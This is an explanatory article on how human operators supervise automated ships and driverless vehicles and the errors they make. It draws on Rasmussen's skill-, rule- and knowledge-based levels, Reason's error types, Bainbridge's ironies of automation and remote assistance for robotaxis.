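# Human operator error in the supervision of automated ships and road vehicles

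## What supervising an automated ship or car involves

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, without steering continuously. A ship's officer does this while an autopilot holds the course, and so does the driver of a car that keeps its own lane and speed. Remote staff who answer a driverless taxi's requests for help do a version of it too. What these operators can see and change varies considerably between jobs, and so do the errors they can make. Their errors also depend on whether they are acting from practised skill, following a stored rule or reasoning about the system, the three levels of control that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished.

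Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to develop the idea of supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy defined it as "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled". Sheridan described the work as a cycle in which the operator plans what the automation should do, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the result. On a ship, an officer plans a passage as a series of waypoints and loads them into the track-control system, which steers from one to the next. For some hours the officer mostly watches. When a fishing boat crosses ahead, the officer takes the ship off its track, and may notice while doing so that the system turns wide in a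 following sea and can allow for that next time.

### On the bridge and at the wheel

The officer of the watch on a merchant ship works from a radar display, an electronic chart that shows the ship's position against the planned route, the identity signals that other ships broadcast, and the view from the windows. Another panel shows what the autopilot is doing, such as holding a heading or following the route. The officer may change the heading or the route, slow the ship, switch to hand steering or call the master. The international collision regulations require a lookout by sight and hearing at all times, even with this equipment. The officer answers to the master for the ship's safety during the watch.

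The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, still counts a ship with an autopilot as conventional, however good the autopilot is. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), a ship becomes a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, when autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. The IMO used to sort these ships into four degrees: a crewed ship with some automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with crew on board, a remotely controlled ship without crew, and a fully autonomous ship. It used these degrees in a review of its treaties, which IMO's *Autonomous shipping* traces from 2021 to 2022. The 2026 code instead requires the owner to describe, for each function, whether it is autonomous or remotely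 operated, which person or software performs it, and who supervises it. DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* explains that the code takes this approach because autonomy will arrive one function and one system at a time. An officer on a fully crewed ship may therefore supervise a system that both chooses and steers a turn to avoid a collision.

For cars, SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to how much of the "dynamic driving task" the system performs. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, break that task into controlling steering and speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, and planning manoeuvres. At Level 2 the system controls steering and speed together, and the driver remains in charge of the rest. The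 driver sees the road and a few symbols on the instrument display that show whether the system is on, and can override it by braking or turning the wheel. The driver is responsible for whatever the system misses, including hazards it gives no warning of. Product names can obscure this responsibility. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision.

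At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within its limits, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over on request. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to safety if it cannot continue, so nobody needs to sit at the wheel. A Level 5 system has no limits on where and when it can drive.

### Remote staff

Driverless taxis run at Level 4, with remote staff to help them. Much of the public information about these staff comes from replies that seven American companies sent to Senator Markey in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes specialists who give a driverless truck information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer or brake it. According to *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026), Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, had about 70 remote agents on duty at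 any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, which suggests that the agents were not watching the cars.

A vehicle in an ambiguous situation sends a request, and the system matches it with an available human agent who has the right training. The agent answers, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool to await a request from another vehicle. In Waymo's reply to Senator Markey, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, described tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is occupied or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and by McNamara's account its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. It is hard to know how often an answer changes what a vehicle does, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how frequently their staff intervene.

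Tesla allows its remote operators to do more. Karen Steakley, who signed Tesla's reply, wrote that they can move a vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards and change its destination. As a last resort they can take direct control, but only if the vehicle is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and they can then drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour.

Whether a remote operator is advising or driving matters for training, law and the errors to expect, but the terms for these roles have been used inconsistently. SAE defines remote assistance as event-driven information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, and remote driving as performing some or all of the driving in real time from a distance. Shi and colleagues found that other documents divide the field differently and use one term for several tasks. They propose classifying the work by where the person's input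 enters the driving process. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and a speed, and acts by commanding the steering, throttle and brakes. The work is remote assistance if the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and remote driving if it goes to the controllers or actuators.

Under this test, the operator's equipment does not determine whether the work is assistance or remote driving. If a car stops for a shadow on the road, an operator might turn a steering wheel and press a pedal to show that the car may cross it. Shi and colleagues count those movements as assistance as long as the software treats them as information about the scene. Tesla's direct control looks like remote driving, even at low speed. Waymo has a tool that is harder to classify, with which a specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles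 per hour and a fixed steering angle. McNamara wrote that nobody had used it outside training. Its classification depends on whether the prompt passes through the car's planner or goes straight to its controllers.

Remote assistance can do more harm than the companies claim. They reason that the vehicle will reject unsafe advice, but Shi and colleagues note that an assistant who declares an area drivable may lead the software to ignore an object it had detected, and that outside its operating limits the vehicle cannot reliably avoid a collision. They therefore want the assistant to watch continuously in such cases. Markey's office cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*,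 suggests that a Waymo car might count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it is requesting help. The comparison reflects the agent's influence over the car, but a Level 2 driver can brake at any moment and a Waymo agent cannot.

Remote staff for ships have wider powers. The IMO defines a remote operator as a qualified person who operates some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operation centre, so the job can include steering as well as supervision. The operator sees the ship through its sensors and a communication link. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) lists operating the ship in several remote-control modes among the competences for a watch officer in such a centre. A human master keeps overall responsibility and may also work ashore if nobody is on board. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability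 gap" in which the master is formally responsible but lacks the information, time or means to act.

### Operating limits and fallback states

How much any of these operators has to do depends on the automation's operating limits, which are the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For cars, these limits are called the operational design domain and may cover types of road, weather and speed. For a ship as a whole, the IMO calls them the operational envelope, which covers the area of operation, radio coverage, traffic, weather and the division of tasks between people and systems. Individual systems on board also have their own design domains. When one system leaves its domain but the ship stays within its envelope, the IMO calls this a degraded state. For example, fog may put a camera outside its domain while radar is still sufficient for the ship to operate.

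A ship that can no longer stay within its envelope should enter a fallback state, a condition that its designers have defined and assessed beforehand, and should notify its crew and remote operators. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in what the IMO calls an unsafe state. The equivalent of a fallback state on the road is the "minimal risk condition", typically a stop at the roadside. Interiano said that an Aurora truck whose request for help goes unanswered should pull safely off the freeway by itself. Reaching a safe condition is harder for a ship, which keeps moving for some distance after its engine stops and then drifts with wind and current. Staying safe may therefore require power, sensors and somebody's attention for hours.

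### Systems in service in late 2026

Partly automated cars are ordinary consumer products, and driverless taxis now operate regularly in several American cities. Waymo, which has opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, served the public in 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles by October, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites a Waymo spokesperson's figure of over half a million trips a week in mid-November. Tesla has run a smaller service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025.

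Shipping is well behind. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports a limited number of crewless or remotely operated ships and a growing number of successful trials. The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships* (2026) credits the container ship Zhi Fei with the first fully autonomous cargo voyage from end to end. The IMO's voluntary code has applied since July 1, 2026, and the organisation expects a binding version to enter into force in January 2032. Most supervisors of automation at sea will therefore be officers on a bridge for some years yet.

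### The ironies of automation

An operator who has to intervene needs situation awareness. The IMO defines it as perceiving the surroundings and the condition of the ship's systems, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. An officer can fail at any of these steps. The officer may not notice an echo on the radar, may notice it but wrongly judge that the other ship will pass clear, or may judge the current situation correctly but not foresee that the other ship is about to turn.

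People who control something by hand pick up much of this awareness as they work. When automation takes over that work, the operator may be left with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for any of them. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) traced this problem to designers who think human operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks that nobody could think how to automate.

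One of a supervisor's duties is to take over when the automation fails, but relying on automation weakens the ability to do so. Manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to correct and when. After years of monitoring, an experienced process operator who could once bring a plant smoothly to a new setting may overshoot and swing around the target as a novice does. Yet takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than average. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is seldom used. Operators need time to understand the current state of the system, which they do not have if they must act at once. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

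The operator's other duty is monitoring. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster, and on more information, than a person can, so the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. At best the operator can judge whether they seem acceptable, and that takes expertise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) likewise states that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking for. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely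 needs a person, may require the most spending on training, because the work itself gives so little practice.

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and offered an argument rather than measurements of ships or cars. The half-hour limit may not apply unchanged to a ship's bridge in busy waters, where there is plenty to look at. The argument fits the Level 2 driver most closely, and that driver may also have only seconds to act. Waymo's agents do not have to keep a long watch, because they wait for requests. But an agent who receives a request has not seen the last few minutes of the scene, and the vehicle sends no request if its software does not detect that it is in difficulty.

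## Skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based control, and the errors of each

Bainbridge's operators lose manual skill through lack of practice, and they also have to reason about rare faults with little time. Jens Rasmussen's three levels of control help to separate these two kinds of difficulty. Rasmussen worked at Risø, the Danish atomic energy laboratory, and wanted to predict how control-room staff would behave in very rare emergencies. Engineers already had equations that described fairly well how a person steers a vehicle, and some hoped to extend them to every decision an operator makes. In a 1983 paper, Rasmussen argued against a single model because people control their actions in different ways depending on how familiar the situation is.

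Rasmussen had sketched the idea nine years earlier in *The human data processor as a system component* (1974), which divides the mind into two cooperating systems. One is fast, handles many things at once and works mostly below awareness. The other is conscious and slow, and mainly handles unique conditions that call for improvisation. The report opens with a passage from the French writer Xavier de Maistre, whose narrator lets his mind wander while he makes toast. He has laid the tongs on the embers, and when a burning log rolls onto the hearth, he automatically reaches for them and burns his fingers.

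### What controls action at each level

At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and practised movements carry it out without conscious attention. A helmsman in a swell anticipates how the ship will swing, because human senses are too slow to guide rapid movements by correcting errors after they occur. He relies on an internal picture of how the ship and the sea behave, and uses his eyes mostly to keep that picture up to date. Engineers call this feedforward control. Rasmussen cited experiments in which people followed a target moving back and forth. Somewhere between half a cycle and one cycle per second, they stopped correcting errors and began to generate the pattern themselves. Conscious thought can still adjust a skill in general terms, as when a driver resolves to be careful on a wet road, but it does not direct the individual movements.

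In rule-based control, a person follows a rule that puts these practised routines in order. The rule may come from experience, a colleague, a written procedure or the person's own planning. An officer who sees another ship crossing from starboard knows to turn to starboard and pass behind it, without needing to think about why. Rasmussen compared how people acquire rules to the survival of the fittest, since they keep whatever has worked. A rule therefore reflects how the system behaved in the past, but not necessarily why it behaved that way.

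When no rule fits, operators have to move to knowledge-based control. They formulate the goal explicitly, think of several plans and test each against the goal. Trial and error on a real ship is dangerous, so they do most of the testing in their heads, using a mental model, which is their internal representation of how the system works. This model can describe the system at different levels of abstraction, from its physical parts to its purpose.

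The boundary between skill-based and rule-based control shifts with a person's training and attention. Smith (2002), in *Rasmussen's (1983) "Typical Levels of Performance" Omega*, draws a practical test from Rasmussen's account: people can state a rule but cannot explain how they exercise a skill.

### Signals, signs and symbols

Each level also uses information differently. In skill-based control, the person acts directly on signals, which are continuous data about where things are and how they are moving. Rule-based control uses signs, which cue a known rule by indicating a state of affairs and what one does about it, by convention or past experience. Knowledge-based control uses symbols, which stand for properties of the system that the person can reason with.

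Rasmussen illustrated this with a flowmeter on a pipe that has a valve. When an operator holds the flow at a set value by watching the distance between the needle and the mark and continually adjusting the valve to close it, the needle is a signal. The operator may also have standard responses, such as adjusting the flow if the valve is open and the needle is off the mark, or recalibrating the meter if the valve is shut and the meter still shows a flow. In these cases, the needle's position is a sign. If the recalibrated meter still shows a flow through the closed valve, the operator has no standard response left and has to work out what could make liquid move through the pipe, such as a leak. The same needle is then a symbol.

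For Rasmussen, the difference between signals, signs and symbols usually lay in the reader's intentions and expectations, not in the kind of display. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* gives good introductory examples: a thermometer as a signal, a traffic light as a sign and a computer's error log as a set of symbols. But an engineer who has seen the same log message a hundred times will treat it as a sign. A designer therefore cannot make operators reason about a fault merely by giving them more data, because they may take all of it as cues for rules they already have.

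### The Three Mile Island testimony

Signs don't help in an unfamiliar situation, because a person cannot use them to predict how the system will respond or to make a new rule. Rasmussen thought people find it hard to switch from signs to symbols, and he quoted two operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a relief valve there stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor, but the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, read high.

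Frederick, one of the operators, told Congress that he had taken the high level to mean too much water in the system. He had interpreted the gauge using the emergency procedure, which covered the accidents the plant's designers had anticipated. He added that hardly any of the instruments directly measured what was going on. If he had treated the reading as a symbol, he might have asked what else could fill the tank. Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit can push water into it. His colleague Faust said the crew considered several procedures, none written for what was happening: "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by".

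Faust's account shows why operators take so long to move from following rules to reasoning. An operator who has not found the right procedure cannot easily tell whether none exists or the search has been too short. Usually one does exist, and training encourages the operator to keep looking. The testimony is only an illustration, because two men gave it after the event and had an interest in blaming the instruments. It cannot show how long operators in general take to start reasoning.

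### Reason's error types

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, assigned a type of error to each of Rasmussen's levels in his 1990 book *Human Error*. He called this scheme the generic error-modelling system (GEMS) in the chapter *Performance levels and error types*. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based.

A slip is an action not carried out as intended, and a lapse is a forgotten step. In both cases the intention was right. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, gives examples from confidential reports by American airline pilots. One captain understood a clearance to descend to 8,000 feet but entered 3,000, which was a slip. Another meant to level off at 10,000 feet but was distracted by the first officer's actions and kept climbing, which was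 a lapse. Both errors happen when attention is elsewhere as a routine needs a check, and Alexander found attention problems in 89% of the lapses and 80% of the slips. Badly timed checks also lead people to omit, repeat or reverse a step, according to Reason's list, which is reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*.

A mistake is an action that was intended but wrong. At the rule-based level, the person may misapply a good rule or apply a bad one. One of Alexander's captains was waiting for the automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet before raising the nose to land. Waiting for them is normally sensible, but they do not sound if the aircraft passes those heights too quickly, and the aircraft landed very hard. Reason lists several conditions that favour such errors. One is the "first exception", the first time that a dependable rule does not cover a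 case. There may also be "countersigns", which indicate that the rule does not apply, among many signs that it does. People may also choose a strong rule, one that has often worked, over another that fits the situation better. A bad rule is faulty in itself, though it may work often enough for people to keep it.

Knowledge-based mistakes come from incomplete or incorrect mental models and from the limits of conscious reasoning. One captain abandoned a landing below 100 feet with the flight directors, which display steering guidance, switched off. He did not know that the automatic thrust control disconnects in those conditions. The engines were still at full power when he began to level off, and the aircraft exceeded its speed limit.

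Even a person with a good model can keep only a few elements of a problem in mind. Rasmussen observed that people therefore prefer a chain of simple steps and rarely go back to try another line of reasoning. Alexander describes a 1981 study by van Eekhout and Rouse that tested 36 marine engineer officers in a simulator of a supertanker's engine control room. The officers made 86 errors in handling faults. In 26% of these they misidentified the failure, and in another 13% they had not observed the system fully before forming a hypothesis. In a further 27% they had a procedure but did not complete it.

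In Reason's model, a person moves up a level after noticing that something is wrong. Slips and lapses usually occur before that point, during routine work with only occasional checks. If a check shows a problem, the person looks for a familiar pattern in it and applies the matching rule. If that rule does not work, the person tries another, and starts to reason from a mental model only when no rules seem to be left. If this reasoning reveals a resemblance to a known problem, the person goes back to following a rule.

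Operators search for a pattern first. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* explains, following Reason, that people look for ready-made answers and that using rules takes less time and effort. This is also reasonable because most problems at work have occurred before. An operator who analysed every alarm from first principles would soon fall behind.

Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, also held that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips, because the action goes exactly to plan and there is no obvious standard for judging the plan. Allwood's 1984 experiment, as reported by Alexander, partly supports him. In it, 16 people solving statistical problems caught 87% of their errors of execution and 52% of their errors of method. In Alexander's own results, however, pilots detected half of their knowledge-based errors themselves, but only 19% of their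 skill-based errors and 10% of their rule-based ones. She suggests that people following a well-established rule are confident and do not check, while people who are improvising feel unsure and watch the result. But only 24 errors in her sample were knowledge-based, and a pilot who corrects a slip immediately has little reason to report it.

### A heading alarm at all three levels

Suppose a crewed cargo ship is heading due east (090 degrees) across open water at 12 knots. The autopilot steers by the gyrocompass. A monitor compares that compass with a magnetic one, after the usual corrections, and sounds an alarm when they differ by 5 degrees. The gyrocompass has begun to drift. The autopilot has kept its reading at 090 by gradually turning the ship to 085, so the heading display shows no error. An hour on this heading would put the ship about a nautical mile north of its intended line.

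The officer might respond to the alarm by switching to hand steering and using the magnetic compass while investigating. Holding the ship steady is skill-based work, and the compass reading is a signal. The officer could reach for the alarm's silence button and press the one next to it, which would be a slip. If a radio call interrupts the work and the officer then forgets to compare the compasses, that is a lapse.

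More probably, the officer will take the alarm as a sign. On this ship it often sounds after a large change of course, because the error of a magnetic compass varies with the heading, and the usual remedy is to enter a new correction. Tonight that makes the compasses agree and stops the alarm but leaves the ship going the wrong way, so the officer has misapplied a good rule. The ship had not changed course for hours, which was a countersign, but the rule had worked every time before. A crew with a badly adjusted monitor might instead learn the bad rule of acknowledging every heading alarm and waiting for it to clear.

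If the alarm comes back, the officer may start to treat the difference between the compasses as a symbol and ask what could cause it. One compass must be wrong, and the officer needs another source to tell which. The satellite receiver shows the ship moving over the ground in the direction 085. The officer knows that a current can push a ship sideways, and concludes that the gyrocompass is right and the current explains the 5 degrees. This is a knowledge-based mistake. The reasoning is coherent, but the mental model lacks the fact that the autopilot follows the gyrocompass, so an error in the compass turns the ship. The officer could expose the fault by taking a bearing of a star with the gyrocompass and comparing it with the star's true direction from the almanac.

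### What automation does to the mix

An autopilot takes over the skilled work of steering, and a collision-avoidance system can apply the rules for giving way. Bainbridge pointed out that the officer is left with the tasks nobody could automate. For Rasmussen, those tasks meant coping with badly structured and probably unforeseen situations. One would therefore expect supervisors to make fewer slips and lapses than people who control a system by hand, and knowledge-based mistakes to make up a larger share of their errors.

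Alexander's reports allow a rough test of whether automation changes the mix of errors, because she compared highly automated airliners with conventional ones of similar size. The mix was almost the same. Skill-based errors made up 76% of the total on the automated aircraft and 75% on the conventional ones, and knowledge-based errors made up 10% and 9% respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant.

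The automation may have changed the skilled work without removing much of it. On the automated aircraft, the non-flying pilot had to enter some of the flight data, such as the target altitude. In the reports where Alexander could tell which pilot had erred, the non-flying pilot made 12 slips on automated aircraft and 2 on conventional ones. These numbers are small, and the reports date from 1988 to 1996, when airline crews still had a good deal to do. But they make it doubtful that automation leaves a person only with rare decisions, since somebody still has to type in the waypoints and can mistype them.

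Remote assistance for driverless taxis may also be less knowledge-based than it appears, because an agent who answers similar requests all day will probably develop rules for most of them. The agent may then misapply a good rule when an unusual scene resembles a common one.

### Coding errors by level

The framework is hard to apply to a particular error because the levels operate together. Rasmussen warned that his diagram showed their interaction only in a rudimentary way. The officer reasoning about the compasses is also steering by skill and reading instruments by rule, and an error in any of these could put the ship off course. Alexander's figures show the difficulty. She independently classified each report as an action omitted or wrongly performed, as a slip, lapse or mistake, and by level. In Reason's model every mistake is rule-based or knowledge-based, so the number of mistakes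 should equal the number of errors at those two levels. She counted 94 mistakes but only 59 such errors, so about 35 reports were classified as both mistakes and skill-based errors.

Coding an error also requires knowing what the person intended. If an altitude window shows 3,000 feet when the clearance was for 8,000, the pilot may have mistyped a number or misheard the controller. The recorded data would look the same in either case, so investigators need the person's own account. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* describes software that finds cases in which a clinician cancels an order and then enters it again differently. The researchers then interview the clinician to learn why the error occurred, and code the answer with a scheme derived from Rasmussen's levels. After a serious accident, such an account may be hard or impossible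 to get because the person has died or is facing prosecution.

Coders can disagree even when they have a full account. Two researchers classified Alexander's reports independently and settled their differences by discussion, but she gives no figure for how often they differed. Researchers have measured agreement for the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a widely used scheme that builds on Reason's work. Its 19 categories include skill-based errors and decision errors, and it also covers supervision and management. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) tested it on military air traffic control incidents. Controllers agreed on the category only 36% of the time, and human factors specialists 35%.

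The scheme's defenders can cite a larger study, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, in which Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) asked 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day course to classify 95 causes taken from real accidents. The researchers concluded that the scheme is reliable and that better training could make it more reliable. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Statisticians usually want at least 0.8, and accept tentative conclusions from about 0.67.

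Across all 19 categories, alpha was 0.67. It was lower for the categories most relevant here, at 0.56 for skill-based errors and 0.46 for decision errors, which include both rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes. The coders also had an easier task than an investigator does, because they were given each cause as a short statement and did not have to find it in a report. Two of the researchers, Wiegmann and Shappell, had created HFACS. The study supports using HFACS to sort causes into broad groups, but it gives much less support to classifying a particular error as skill-based.

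Hospitals have had somewhat better results with another scheme, the Eindhoven Classification Model, which *Delayed Recognition of Deterioration of Patients in General Wards* traces to Rasmussen's levels and Reason's approach. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* reports a kappa of 0.70 for agreement on the main categories of cause and 0.63 for the complete scheme. Kappa is a similar measure, with the same values for chance and perfect agreement. Coders agreed less well, at 0.45, on how many root causes an incident had. These figures do not measure agreement on the three levels alone, because the scheme also includes technical and organisational causes, which are presumably easier to tell apart than a misapplied rule and a slip.

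Rasmussen's and Reason's models remain a standard part of education in safety-critical industries, according to *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*. Skill-based errors are the most common type in studies like Alexander's. *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance* (2002) attributes this to opportunity, because people perform skilled actions far more often than they solve new problems. The study examined 99 errors reported by 72 aircraft mechanics, and used observations of 25 mechanics at work to estimate how often each type of error could have occurred. After adjusting for opportunities, the researchers found that skill-based work was the most reliable and knowledge-based work the least. They recommended directing safety measures at the parts of a job that depend on rules and reasoning. These are also the parts that automation is most likely to leave to a supervisor.

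## How an operator's knowledge of the system is organised

An operator who has run out of rules has to reason from a mental model, so the content of that model matters. In a 1979 report, *On the Structure of Knowledge*, Rasmussen proposed an account of that content based on verbal protocols, which are transcripts of people thinking aloud on the job. Control-room operators and technicians repairing electronic instruments described equipment in quite different terms depending on what they were trying to do. Someone repairing a pump thinks of a casing with a leaking seal, while someone deciding whether an engine can keep running thinks of the same pump as a supply of cooling water.

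### Five levels, from form to purpose

Rasmussen arranged these descriptions in five levels, which engineers now call the abstraction hierarchy. The lowest level, physical form, covers the appearance, material and location of the parts. Physical function covers what those parts do mechanically, electrically or chemically. Functional structure describes the same processes in terms of standard functions, such as cooling or feedback control, that many kinds of equipment could perform. Abstract function describes the flow of energy, material or information through the system without reference to the equipment. The top level is the system's purpose.

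An operator can move up a level to see why something is there, or down a level to see how it works. A hydraulic pump runs to turn the rudder, the rudder turns to keep the ship on its heading, and the ship keeps its heading to reach port without running aground. The same purpose can also be achieved in more than one way. A ship with two propellers can steer by running one faster than the other, and an officer who keeps the rudder's purpose in mind may think of this when the rudder jams.

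Moving up the levels also adds information, as Rasmussen and Lind explained in *Coping with complexity* (1981). The higher levels contain the principles that make the parts work together, which come from the system's purpose. Nobody could tell from a rudder and a compass alone that one should follow the other. The higher levels therefore provide the standards for proper function, while the causes of faults lie at the lower levels, where physical parts wear out and break. An operator recognises a disturbance as a gap between what the system should be doing and what it is doing, and can describe that gap at any of the five levels.

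How abstractly a person thinks about a system is separate from how much of it they consider at once. An engineer can describe a whole ship by its physical form or a single valve by its purpose. In practice, though, people thinking about purpose usually consider the whole system, while people thinking about form usually look at one component. Rasmussen and Lind noted that operators also start up a plant in stages, building small working units into larger ones. On a ship, the engineers get the lubrication and cooling systems running before starting the main engine.

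### A ship's steering and propulsion

The table applies the five levels to a ship. Its last column lists what a remote operator cannot sense directly.

| Level | Steering | Propulsion | What a person ashore misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the ship on a safe track | Arrive on time, with power in hand to manoeuvre | Personal danger, which helps to keep a crew alert |
| Abstract function | Information about a heading error leads to a turning force | Energy in the fuel becomes thrust, which balances the water's resistance | Little, because people aboard also depend on calculated values |
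| Functional structure | A control loop compares the heading with the order and corrects it | Power generation, transmission, cooling and lubrication | The swing and heel that show how readily the ship responds |
| Physical function | Pumps force oil into cylinders that turn the rudder | A diesel engine turns a shaft and a propeller | The sound and vibration of pumps, engine and shaft |
| Physical form | Rudder, pipes, seals and the compartment at the stern | Engine, bearings, fuel lines and tanks | The smell of fuel, the heat of a bearing, the feel of a loose part |

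Most of the losses are at the lower levels, where faults begin. For example, a seal in the steering gear may start to leak as the ship enters a channel. The pump then cannot hold its pressure, so the rudder moves slowly and the autopilot's corrections come late. The ship begins to weave towards the edge of the channel, and a fault in its physical form now threatens its purpose.

Rasmussen and Lind thought that the operator should work in the opposite direction, from the top down. The officer should first judge the overall consequences and decide whether to slow down or anchor, then look for other resources, such as a second pump, and only then look for the leak. This order deals with the most urgent matters first and gradually narrows the search. On a crewed ship, somebody can then walk aft and find the oil on the deck. The remote operator of an uncrewed ship may manage the first two steps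 well, but has to look for the leak using only the installed cameras and sensors.

### Variables, objects and remembered patterns

Mental models also differ in what they are made of. Some consist of variables and the relations between them. For example, the sideways force on a rudder is roughly proportional to the square of the speed of the water passing it, so halving the speed cuts the force to about a quarter. A person who knows this can predict that a slowing ship will become hard to steer, and that a short burst from the propeller will help by driving water past the rudder.

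Other models consist of objects and events, as in "the pump stopped, so the pressure fell, so the rudder stuck." Rasmussen and Lind observed that everyday reasoning takes this form, and that it makes complexity manageable because a word like "stuck" stands for a large set of physical variables. Such a model is quick to use and good for tracing a fault from cause to effect, but it works less well for quantities and feedback loops. The autopilot that followed a drifting gyrocompass is hard to understand as a chain of events because it both responded to the heading and changed it.

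Much of what experienced operators know takes two other forms. They remember state patterns, such as the combination of lamps and pressures that shows an engine is ready to start, and procedures, which are sequences of actions. Neither the procedures nor the signs that cue them explain causes, and both are little help in an unfamiliar state.

Many state patterns start as correlations. Operators notice which readings usually go together and use one or two convenient ones to represent the whole set. Rasmussen and Lind called this a "very efficient trick, but disastrous when faults change the system's behaviour". For instance, an engineer may treat a normal cooling-water temperature as proof that the water is flowing. If the flow stops, the sensor may sit in a pocket of cool water and still show a normal temperature while the engine overheats.

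### A driverless taxi and its remote agent

A driverless taxi's physical form includes its lenses, tyres and bodywork. At the level of physical function, its sensors register light and radio waves, a data link carries pictures, and motors and brakes change its speed. Its functional structure consists of sensing, planning and control, with an extra loop through the remote agent. At the level of abstract function, the most important flow is information, as evidence about the scene becomes a judgement about which space is free, and then a path. The taxi's purpose is to carry passengers safely without getting in other people's way.

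The agent sees only part of this. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, view a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and rewind the recordings. By comparing the video with the three-dimensional picture, an agent may notice that the software has missed or misread something. These tools are visual, so they do not convey the feel of a slippery surface or the jolt of a wheel hitting a kerb. The pictures also arrive slightly late, with a median one-way delay that Waymo gives as about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 2 metres in the shorter time and more than 3 in the longer.

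The car and the agent communicate mainly through questions and answers. In Waymo's example, a car that meets an unusual arrangement of cones sends a question about which lane they close. The agent can answer by knowing how people set out roadworks, without knowing how the sensors or the planner work. Waymo says its vetting includes a driving licence check and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition, which suit a job of interpreting scenes.

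The software has already classified the problem, and may have placed it at the wrong level. An agent can correctly identify a closed lane while the car still blocks somebody who urgently needs to pass. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. The officer needed to know very little about the software to see that the car was failing at the level of purpose.

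### The decision ladder

The abstraction hierarchy describes what an operator knows about a system, and Rasmussen's decision ladder describes the steps by which the operator might use that knowledge. Suppose a low-pressure alarm on a steering pump alerts a ship's officer. The officer observes the gauges and the movement of the rudder and identifies that one pump is failing. The officer then evaluates what this means for the ship's safety, chooses a goal, such as restoring the steering before the next bend, plans how to reach it and acts. Rasmussen and Lind (1982), in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, explained that each step ends in a "state of knowledge" from which the next can start. An operator can therefore put a decision together from standard pieces and reuse solutions from earlier cases.

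Experts often skip steps. One officer may start the standby pump as soon as the alarm sounds. Another may look at the gauges, recognise a familiar pattern and recall the procedure for it without asking what is wrong with the pump. These shortcuts are rule-based, so they fail when a case looks familiar but is not. If the oil is escaping from a pipe that both pumps feed, starting the standby pump will empty the system faster.

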